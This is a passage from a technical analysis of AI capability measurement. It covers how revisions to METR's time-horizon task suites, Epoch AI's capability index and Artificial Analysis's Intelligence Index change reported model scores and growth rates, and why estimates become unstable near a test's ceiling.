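Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Because the test compares the two programs on the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Suppose success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, but the differences between the two programs have a standard deviation of only 15 points. With 170 tasks, the standard error would be 4.3 points for an unpaired comparison and 1.2 points for a paired one.

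Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that these two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. It also compared scores on each task across the five models. Only three tasks differed significantly, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance among 170 tasks at the 5% level. Average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher with Inspect on 31. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. METR attributed the split to GPT-4o and o3, and found no systematic pattern when it examined the outlying tasks in detail.

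### Joining the old and new scores

No model from before 2023 has a TH1.1 score, so a trend line that starts in 2019 requires linking, or joining scores from the two versions. METR kept the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used TH1.1 horizons for the later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as with TH1 scores alone, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

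The unchanged figure is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears. If an evaluator revises the height of each point by $\Delta y_i$, the slope of a least-squares line changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)\,\Delta y_i}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the release date of model $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average date. The effect of a revision therefore depends only on the dates and the sizes of the changes. Take the three models that METR carried over and six that it re-estimated: the two GPT-4 versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The revisions add 0.05 doublings a year to a line through all nine, which would shorten a 196-day doubling time to 191 days. They add 0.54 doublings a year to a line through the last six, which would shorten 165 days to 133. METR's own fit since 2023 gave 131.

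The same revisions affect the shorter line eleven times as much because the GPT-4 models are at the start of the short series, where moving a point tilts the line most. In the long series they are near the middle, where moving a point hardly tilts the line. An evaluator that checks only the long-run slope could miss a large change in what its suite measures.

METR's method assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons on TH1.1. If their horizons had instead fallen by nearly half, as those of the two GPT-4 versions did on average, the long-run doubling time would be about 180 days. A drop that large is unlikely because these models' horizons depend almost entirely on the tiny tasks, and METR added only longer ones. The fitted curve already predicted that the models would almost certainly fail longer tasks, so adding more such tasks barely changes the curve.

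The join lies between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's lower horizon makes progress look slow just after the join and fast later. Anyone who finds a bend in the linked series near the join should check whether it also appears without the link. METR's graph makes this check easier by using different colors for TH1 and TH1.1 points and marking the three carried-over points with both. METR's web page with the current graph also keeps the two versions as separate series.

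### Why no single conversion factor works

It would be simpler to multiply every TH1 horizon by one number. Seven models have published horizons on both suites, and they disagree about what the number should be:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 1.07 |
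| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 1.11 |

The conversion factors differ widely between models, although their geometric mean is 0.96, which is close to no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a TH1 horizon of 122 minutes but no published TH1.1 figure. Its converted horizon would be 52 minutes using the factor for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 189 minutes using GPT-5's factor.

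A single factor also can't reproduce the change in the trend, because it leaves the slope alone. A conversion with two adjustable numbers does better. Fitted to the seven models, it is

$$h_{\text{new}} \approx 58 \times \left(\frac{h_{\text{old}}}{58}\right)^{1.26}$$

with both horizons in minutes. Horizons below about an hour get shorter, longer ones get longer still, and each doubling on the old suite becomes 1.26 doublings on the new one. The ratio of METR's doubling times since 2023, 165 to 131, is also 1.26. Individual models still miss by a wide margin. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 173 minutes instead of 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 440 instead of 320.

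The GPT-4 models' horizon estimates probably moved so much because both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. In that range, a slight change in measured ability moves the horizon a long way, so a few new or repaired tasks can cut it in half. The same change would move a two-hour horizon much less. The trend line since 2023 therefore starts from the least stable horizons in the series.

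The January revisions to models' horizon estimates ranged from a 57% cut to a 55% increase, even though the two suites had 102 identical tasks and covered the same kinds of work. In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) observes that if a model's horizon were stable across tasks, an evaluator could predict its performance on a new task without testing it there. Linking would then be unnecessary, because a model with a two-hour horizon on one suite would have a two-hour horizon on any other.

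### How the new tasks changed the recent rate

Two models illustrate the effect on the slope. OpenAI released the later GPT-4 version on November 6, 2023, and 749 days afterward Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On TH1, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 289 minutes, which is 5.1 doublings, or one every 147 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 116 days.

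Nearly nine-tenths of that difference comes from GPT-4. Its horizon fell by only five minutes, while that of Opus 4.5 rose by 31, but the slope depends on ratios, and five minutes was more than half of GPT-4's earlier horizon. A team checking the recent speed-up should therefore have looked closely at the tasks that take a few minutes, as well as at the newest models and the longest tasks, where it would naturally concentrate.

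Over a short period, the new suite can shift the rate in the opposite direction. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and their horizons imply a doubling time of 102 days on TH1 and 188 days on TH1.1, because the revision raised GPT-5's horizon by far more than Opus 4.5's. As a result, Opus 4.5 looked like a leap from GPT-5 on TH1 but was a fairly ordinary step up on TH1.1.

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for frontier models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those since 2024. METR described the first change as 20% faster progress, but it was the doubling time that fell by about 20%. The rate of progress rose by 26%, from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year. The two percentages differ more for larger changes. For example, a 50% shorter doubling time means a 100% faster rate. Evaluators should say which percentage they are reporting.

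The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* called the faster estimate the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. The long-run rate on TH1 was 1.86 doublings a year. Starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019 raises that to 2.21, and changing the suite raises it to 2.79. So more than 60% of the apparent speed-up over the long-run rate came from remeasuring old models. That part could still be real, if TH1 had understated how fast models were improving all along, but it does not show that progress sped up in January.

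METR noted that 131 days is inside the TH1 confidence interval of 129 to 211. It also explained why this is not very reassuring: the interval shows how much the result might change with a completely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 share many of theirs. For two suites of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tasks with $k$ in common, the variance of the difference between their average scores is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2} - \frac{2k}{n_1 n_2}$$

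if the tasks are independent and count equally. The more tasks the suites share, the less their results should differ. If doubling times behave like averages in this respect, the gap between 165 and 131 days is about two standard errors when the 53 changed tasks count as new, and three when they count as shared. This is a rough calculation, because METR's tasks come in related families and the two fits used slightly different sets of models. Still, it suggests that luck in drawing tasks from a single pool is not the whole explanation.

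METR similarly thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different underlying trend. It called this a natural result of updating the task pool without rigid selection criteria. METR considered the new suite an improvement overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

That was a reasonable trade-off, though "slight" is more accurate for the horizons of recent Claude models than for the growth rate. A written rule for which tasks qualify would reduce the problem by keeping the mix of subjects and the quality standard constant, but it could not eliminate the problem, because the evaluator is adding tasks specifically to change the suite's selection of long tasks.

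### TH2 and the update of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision, TH2, which covers public models and focuses on abilities that matter for AI research and development. It extends the suite to tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal took both figures from the news site The Information.

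The two figures fit the earlier series if an hour means the same thing on both suites. Claude Opus 4.5 had a TH1.1 horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take ten and a half months, until early October 2026. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, it would take until the second week of December.

The original plot, from March 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both report it as four months, which makes the new figure look like a small increase in speed. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2023. The new rate, about 110 days, is faster than that but slower than the 89 days TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. Whether progress has sped up or slowed down between the two suites therefore depends on the starting date,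 and a comparison is meaningful only if both lines start on the same date.

A second join also gives errors in task length another way to affect the slope. Suppose models are spread evenly over $T$ years and the evaluator switches suites after a fraction $f$ of that time. If the new suite's horizons are too high by $\Delta$ doublings relative to the old one's, the slope is too steep by

$$\frac{6 f (1-f)\,\Delta}{T}$$

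doublings a year. If TH2's human times had the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 or 1.2 doublings, and TH1.1's did not, a line from early 2023 with a switch in early 2026 would be off by about 0.3 doublings a year, and the true doubling time might be 4 months instead of 3.6. For a line that started in early 2025, with the switch near its middle, the true figure could be 5 months. An error in the opposite direction would make the true doubling time shorter than the published one.

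This makes the timing of the long tasks the most important thing to check in the new suite. Kinniment and colleagues have one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people, and another on diagnostics for the time horizon. Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A useful plot would show how hard each task is for AI models against how long it takes people, with old and new tasks in different colors. If the new tasks lie on the same curve as the old ones, the human times for the two sets are comparable. If the new tasks are easier for models than old tasks of the same length, the horizons of the newest models are too long.

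The update also includes MCI, METR's own capability index, which uses a separate modeling method. An index can generally link two task suites without human completion times. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, so it can place old and new tasks on one scale as long as some models have attempted both. However, an index score doesn't show whether a model can do a week's work. Having both measures helps locate errors. If the horizon jumped when the suite changed but the index did not, the human times would be the first thing to check.

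METR kept some of its new results, from tasks that call for judgment, separate from the trend line. In one task, models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful. In another, Newsroom America reports, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to use for such work because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

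Adding such tasks to the main suite would have affected the trend line differently depending on their length. Suppose one task in five, at every length, needed a kind of judgment that no model has. A model would then have to solve 62.5% of the other tasks to reach 50% overall. With a success curve of slope $\beta = 1$, every horizon would fall by 40% and the doubling time would stay the same. If only the long tasks needed that judgment, only the newest models' horizons would fall, so progress would seem to slow when the suite changed.

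Scoring is also a problem, because calculating a time horizon requires classing every attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's July note, many tasks with a continuous score use a single threshold of human effort, so a model passes if it does as well as people who spent, say, eight hours. Applying this to a task where staff members judge the quality of an idea would require people to do the same task under the same conditions as the model, and the same judges to grade both sets of ideas without knowing which came from the model.

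Separating the two groups of tasks is therefore sensible, but it means the 3.6-month doubling time describes progress only on work with checkable results. Measuring how fast models are improving at the judgment tasks requires a separate series.

### Freezing the suite, running both versions or starting again

Using the same tasks indefinitely keeps results comparable, but it also preserves any broken tasks and scoring errors. The suite also stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. METR's TH1 series ends with models from November 2025.

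Freezing part of the suite is more practical. The 102 tasks that are identical in TH1 and TH1.1 could serve as an anchor, because any change in a model's results on them can only come from the software or from luck. If the doubling time since 2023 were still around 165 days on those tasks alone, the new and edited tasks would explain the faster rate. If it were closer to 131 days, the tasks that were later removed or edited had made the earlier rate look slower. An evaluator can calculate this from its stored results with almost no extra work. But TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the anchor provides little information about the strongest models.

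The best way to see how horizons change is to run the same models on both versions of the task suite, and the choice of models matters more than their number. If the models all have similar ability, the evaluator can estimate how much horizons rise or fall but not whether the trend's slope changes. Models near the old suite's ceiling are particularly poor choices because their horizon estimates are imprecise. On TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 11 times the lower end. A few models with horizons ranging from minutes to a couple of hours would be more useful than a dozen recent releases.

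Starting a new series avoids assumptions about how to link new scores to old ones, but a series with no history can't give a reliable growth rate. With five models over six months and a typical scatter of half a doubling, the slope would have a standard error of about 1.5 doublings a year, nearly half the rate that TH2 now shows. The evaluator can fix this by running older models on the new suite. METR's TH1.1 line since 2023 is built this way and needs no carried-over scores. The 196-day figure does need them, because nobody can easily run GPT-2 on the new suite.

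The most defensible approach for an evaluator with limited time is to rerun as many frontier models as it can, carry over scores only for the rest, and publish the rate with and without the carried-over scores. The evaluator should also publish the old suite's rate for the same period and models. METR's January tables come close to this, but their two fits did not use exactly the same models.

Linking each suite only to the one before it adds error with every change. If each link has an independent error of half a doubling, the combined error is 0.7 doublings (a factor of 1.6) after two links and a full doubling after four. An index that its publisher refits continuously, such as Epoch AI's, has no single date at which the test changes, but its old scores keep changing.

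## Revising a composite index when benchmarks are added or dropped

METR changed its task suite twice in 20 months, while Artificial Analysis released four new versions of its Intelligence Index in September 2026 alone. Composite indexes change this often because their benchmarks become too easy at different times, and the publisher can replace one and keep the rest. In some indexes, adding one benchmark also changes the scores of models tested years earlier, including models that nobody can run anymore.

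Epoch AI recalculates every score, old and new, when its data change. Artificial Analysis instead averages a fixed list of benchmarks and starts a new version of its index when the list changes.

### How Epoch AI calculates its index

Each model in the Epoch Capabilities Index has a capability $C_m$, which is its published score. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them to predict how well the model will do on the benchmark:

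$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 capability points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Frontier models have recently gained 14 points a year, so at that rate the rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

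Slopes also affect how much each benchmark counts. When a model scores near 50% on a benchmark, an estimate of its capability from that score alone has a typical error of $4s/\alpha_b$ index points, where $s$ is the noise in the benchmark's scores. If the noise is 10 percentage points on both benchmarks, the error is 1.9 points for ARC-AGI and 5 for WeirdML. Precision is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so ARC-AGI would count almost seven times as much for a model at that level. Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, and one steep benchmark can change the index more than several shallow ones.

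Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and recent models would all score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. The two benchmarks can still share a scale because they are linked by the scores of intermediate models on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

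Anthropic made AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, by using Epoch AI's method and adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, scores on the two indexes are not comparable because so little data connects the internal results to the public ones.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 points to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper therefore gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty because they are set by definition, and the interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

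The paper used least squares to find the best-fitting values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. It first adjusts scores for guessing, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains. On a test with four answer choices, 25% becomes zero and 62.5% becomes 50%. A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

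### How a new benchmark changes an old score

In this invented example, three models have scores on two benchmarks, and the evaluator later adds a third benchmark. The middle and new models are the reference models, fixed at 130 and 150. To keep the arithmetic short, all the slopes are equal.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | not tested | not tested |
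| Middle | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| New | not tested | 80% | 80% |

If all benchmarks have the same slope, the capability gap between two models is proportional to the difference in their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, on any benchmark used to test both, because the benchmark's difficulty cancels out. Scores of 20%, 50% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39.

The middle model is 1.39 ahead of the old one on benchmark 1, and the new model is 2.77 ahead of the middle one on benchmark 2. The second gap is defined as 20 points, so the first, which is half as large, is 10 points. The old model scores 120.

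On benchmark 3, the new model is only 1.39 ahead of the middle one in log-odds. If the evaluator fits the log-odds and gives both benchmarks equal weight, the estimated gap between these two models is the average of their gaps on the two benchmarks, 2.08. But the gap must still be 20 points, so each unit of log-odds now equals 9.6 points instead of 7.2. The old model's distance from the middle one grows from 10 points to 13.3, and its score falls to 116.7, although nobody retested it or found a mistake in its results.

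Adding benchmark 3 also changes the trend. If the models came out a year apart, the index at first shows progress doubling from 10 to 20 points a year. With benchmark 3 included, progress speeds up by only half, from 13.3 to 20. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up around April 2024 depends on a similar ratio, because both reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, came out after that date. A refit keeps those two models 20 points apart and can change only how far apart the other models are in comparison.

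Adding one benchmark to an index of 41 has a much smaller effect than in this example. Epoch AI's *FAQ* tells readers to expect a model's score to shift slightly even when the model's own data have not changed.

### How far Epoch AI's scores have moved

The paper and Epoch AI's September 2026 data both give scores for three OpenAI models, o1-mini, o1 and o3. The units differ, but this doesn't affect o1's relative position between the other two. In the paper, the scores are 2.16, 2.28 and 2.51, which places o1 a third of the way from o1-mini to o3. In the later data, they are 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1, which places o1 nearly three-fifths of the way, so most of the progress now comes before o1 rather than after it.

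New benchmarks are only one possible cause of the shift, since Epoch AI also changed its fitting method and the paper's figures are for the models' high-effort settings. Errors in the later scores could explain part of it too. If o1-mini were at the top of its 90% interval (138.0), o1 would be about halfway from o1-mini to o3. If o1 were instead at the bottom of its own interval (140.9), it would be about two-fifths of the way. Whatever the cause, the rate between two neighboring models is too unstable to quote without the date of the fit.

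Epoch AI suspects that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet and most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve relating capability to benchmark score. As stronger models arrive, the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks should fall, and the index scores of models tested on them can shift too.

The choice of benchmark subjects matters because the index reduces every model to one number. In the paper, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Adding five programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models relative to Gemini models and revise earlier scores throughout the series, even if every new result was correct.

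Epoch AI can also change which result represents a model. Aigazine reports that the index switched to using each model's best result across settings, such as different reasoning modes, instead of scoring each setting separately. This helps models tested at many settings more than models tested at only one, so part of a rise in scores under the new rule could come from more thorough testing.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard statistical methods were designed. An exam board may have thousands of test-takers who answer the same questions, whereas Epoch AI's paper had 179 models, many of them closely related, and four-fifths of its score table was empty. Evaluators therefore have more reason to check that a trend holds when they leave out a few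 benchmarks.

When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon on METR's graph. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the index's benchmarks, so agreement between the two is a weaker check on the index than it would be if they shared no data.

### Artificial Analysis and its numbered versions

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average:

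$$\text{index} = \sum_b w_b\, s_b$$

Here $s_b$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ and $w_b$ is a weight that Artificial Analysis chooses. Testing a new model doesn't change the older models' index scores, but replacing a benchmark changes every model's. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, and 20% on a replacement with the same weight, its index score drops by 7 points.

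In January 2026, version 4.0 removed three benchmarks that the best models had nearly mastered and added harder ones. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to about 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) made another large change in June with version 4.1, which gave more weight to tasks that models carry out over many steps with tools. It removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, and replaced three other tests with newer versions that together made up half the index. A copy of the version 4.0 ranking from May 31, in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), makes it possible to compare the two:

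| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 10 when the mix of tests changed, although neither model had changed. Both figures are correct for their own mix of tests, but neither measures how far apart the two models are in general.

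The table also shows how hard it is to convert scores between versions. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1. Adding back the 5 points that Opus 4.8 lost would put it at 65 on the old version, while adding back Gemini's 11 would put it at 71. The first estimate is better, because six days before the change, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model, and GPT-5.5 had 60. An evaluator that has to convert a score should therefore use models with similar ability and similar strengths.

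Some new versions matter less. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one benchmark for version 4.1.1 and changed the AI models that grade answers on three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis then switched all its published results to the new version. Changing a grader is easier than changing a test, because the evaluator can regrade stored answers even if the model that wrote them is no longer available.

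Anyone who plotted the highest published score between August 2025 and August 2026 could have drawn a line through 69, 73, 50, 61, 60 and 63, which would have shown a decline over the year even though the models improved.

### Version 5.0

Artificial Analysis (2026) had deliberately delayed changes to keep the index stable during a run of major model releases. In September, it decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5 and began making interim updates. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes:

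| Version | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) |
| 4.3 (September) | τ³-Banking (customer service), Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA (office tasks), SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long texts), Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt (physics) | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond (a refined Humanity's Last Exam), CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) |

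Version 5.0 also introduced a new edition of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. By then, every benchmark in the June version had been changed or dropped. Tests that were new or altered since the previous version made up 65% of the index, so a model needed a lot of new testing to get a version 5.0 score.

Most older models did not get a version 5.0 total score right away. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the 110 entries. On November 2, only 15 of those 87 had a version 5.0 total. Raschka keeps the version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field and does not convert them, which is the right choice after a change this large. Because of the missing scores, a version 5.0 trend line would have had few older points.

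Removing easy questions from a benchmark lowers scores, just as adding hard ones does. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the original 70 problems in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 19 of the other 40 scores 70% on the full set but 47.5% on the harder subset. At a weight of 10%, the difference lowers its index score by 2.25 points.

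The selection could also put the seven models at a slight disadvantage. A problem stayed in if one of them missed it even once in 35 attempts, and some of those misses were bad luck. If Artificial Analysis counts the same attempts toward the seven models' scores, the unlucky misses still count against them, while many of their lucky correct answers were removed with the dropped problems. A later model of equal ability would then score slightly higher. Running the seven again on the chosen problems would remove the bias.

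The index's AA-Briefcase component combines graded criteria with head-to-head comparisons into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, so a model's rating can shift as new models join. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Because AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, 100 rating points are worth 0.75 index points. Freezing keeps old totals stable, but the rating on a model's page can still change. As Raschka notes, anyone who recalculates the total from the current component scores may get a different answer.

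### Keeping a separate index for trends

The blogger datamager wanted to know how much the best model had improved since January 2025 but found that the top Artificial Analysis score had fallen, so datamager used item response theory to build an index from the same benchmark data and froze old scores. The scale sets o1, as launched in December 2024, at 1,200 points. When a new benchmark arrives, models that already have scores determine its difficulty, and the benchmark then helps score newer models. GPT-4 Turbo scores 530 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900.

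In a replay of four versions of the Intelligence Index, adding benchmarks did not change datamager's old scores. The design guarantees this, so it does not show that the scores are right. A better test measured the frozen models again with a new set of benchmarks, and their scores stayed within 1%. The same version change moved the official scores by about 30% on average.

Freezing scores prevents the evaluator from using later evidence to correct an early one. If o1's initial rating was too high relative to GPT-4 Turbo's, the error remains, and some of it carries over to every benchmark that datamager calibrated with those models. In Epoch AI's index, new data can correct such an error, which is the main advantage of letting old scores move. A stable scale also does not guarantee a stable forecast. Datamager extends the line at both 302 and 519 points a year, which gives 2,346 or 2,667 points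 at the end of 2027.

Artificial Analysis has since adopted a similar solution. The Japanese version of its trends page, *AIトレンド*, once plotted version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index over time. By late November, the charts in *AI Trends* used a separate Progress Index, also built with item response theory, so that readers can compare models released years apart. The Intelligence Index remains the main ranking of current models.

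It makes sense to use separate indexes for choosing a model and for tracking trends. Someone choosing a model today needs tests that separate current models and resemble real work, and has little use for the comparison with 2023 that matters most for a trend line. An evaluator that uses one index for both has to either keep old benchmarks that no longer help buyers or discard results that the trend depends on.

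### Which approach suits a trend line

| | Epoch AI's index | Intelligence Index | datamager's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Can move with every refit | Stay fixed within a version, apart from regrading | Stay fixed |
| Growth rates after a change of benchmarks | Epoch AI recalculates them for the whole series | Not comparable across versions | Stay the same, including any early errors |
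| Models that nobody can run | Keep their old results and stay on the scale | Cannot take the new tests | Keep their frozen scores |
| Last year's graph | Requires last year's data and code | Requires a saved copy | Remains part of the current graph |

Epoch AI's approach is the best of the three for measuring a rate of progress, because it uses all the evidence and applies one method to the whole series. Its rates can still change after a refit. Epoch AI says it may revisit its two reference models. Choosing new ones would multiply every slope by the same number, so "14 points a year" might become 12 or 17, but a claim that progress had doubled would not change. New benchmarks, however, can change the ratio between slopes, as in the example with three models. An evaluator that reports a speed-up from such an index should therefore fit the same models with and without the latest benchmarks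 and publish both ratios, much as METR published growth rates from both of its suites.

Epoch AI's index still includes old benchmarks that the best models mastered long ago, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions. Early models' scores depend on such tests, and withdrawn models cannot be given new ones. If Epoch AI dropped the old benchmarks, some early models would have fewer than four usable scores and would disappear from the index, and the remaining early models would be less strongly linked to current ones.

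An index that keeps changing is also hard to check afterward. Datamager had to find the old Artificial Analysis rankings in the Internet Archive. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) includes one earlier graph and lists the seven benchmarks behind it, none of which is in version 5.0 in its original form. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the index's code, but today's code and data will not reproduce last September's scores. An evaluator can make old scores reproducible by saving a dated file of benchmark results, settings and final scores with each update. The file would be small, since the paper's data set had only 1,324 scores. It could also include scores from private tests without revealing the questions.

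## Reporting models that are near the ceiling of a test

Developers tend to release better models faster than evaluators can build harder tests. METR described its TH1.1 suite as nearly saturated in February 2026, but its longer suite, TH2, didn't arrive until November. In the nine months between, METR had to decide what to publish about models that could do almost every task in TH1.1.

### Why the estimate becomes unstable

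An attempt at a task gives the most information about a model's horizon when the model has an even chance of success. If the slope of the success curve is known, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.02 at a 98% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. Together, these tasks give about as much information about its horizon as six tasks at even odds would, and this holds only if the logistic curve has the right shape.

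The easier tasks mostly determine the slope of the curve, while the few hard ones determine where it crosses 50%. In a simplified example, the easier tasks fix the slope $\beta$, and five tasks that each take people 16 hours fix the horizon. If the model solves $k$ of the five, the odds formula gives

$$h = 16 \times \left(\frac{k}{5-k}\right)^{1/\beta} \text{ hours}$$

| Long tasks solved | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
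|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 64 hours | 161 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

Solving one more task can add either 13 or 130 hours to the horizon, depending on a slope estimated from much easier tasks. With 20 of the harder tasks and a slope of 1, solving 11 instead of 10 would raise the horizon only from 16 hours to about 20.

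TH1.1 also has 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours, so its estimates are more stable than these. But Barry's March analysis for METR (2026) found the same kind of instability at the top of the suite. When he changed every result on short tasks to a success, the 50% horizon fell substantially for only one model, Opus 4.6, which was then closest to the ceiling. Errors in the recorded task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. Barry also tried a flexible curve that assumes no overall shape. When he added noise to the task lengths, this curve sometimes never fell to 50% for Opus 4.6, so it gave no horizon.

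### The measurement of Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to the graph on May 8. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful" than those with better task coverage. METR therefore gave no exact figure and put a notice on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

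METR said the tasks in the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that results above 16 hours were not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

"At least 16 hours" means that METR's calculation gave a result of 16 hours or more and that METR declined to say how much more. It does not mean that METR was confident the true horizon was above 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours. That figure is a more cautious lower limit, but it accounts only for uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite.

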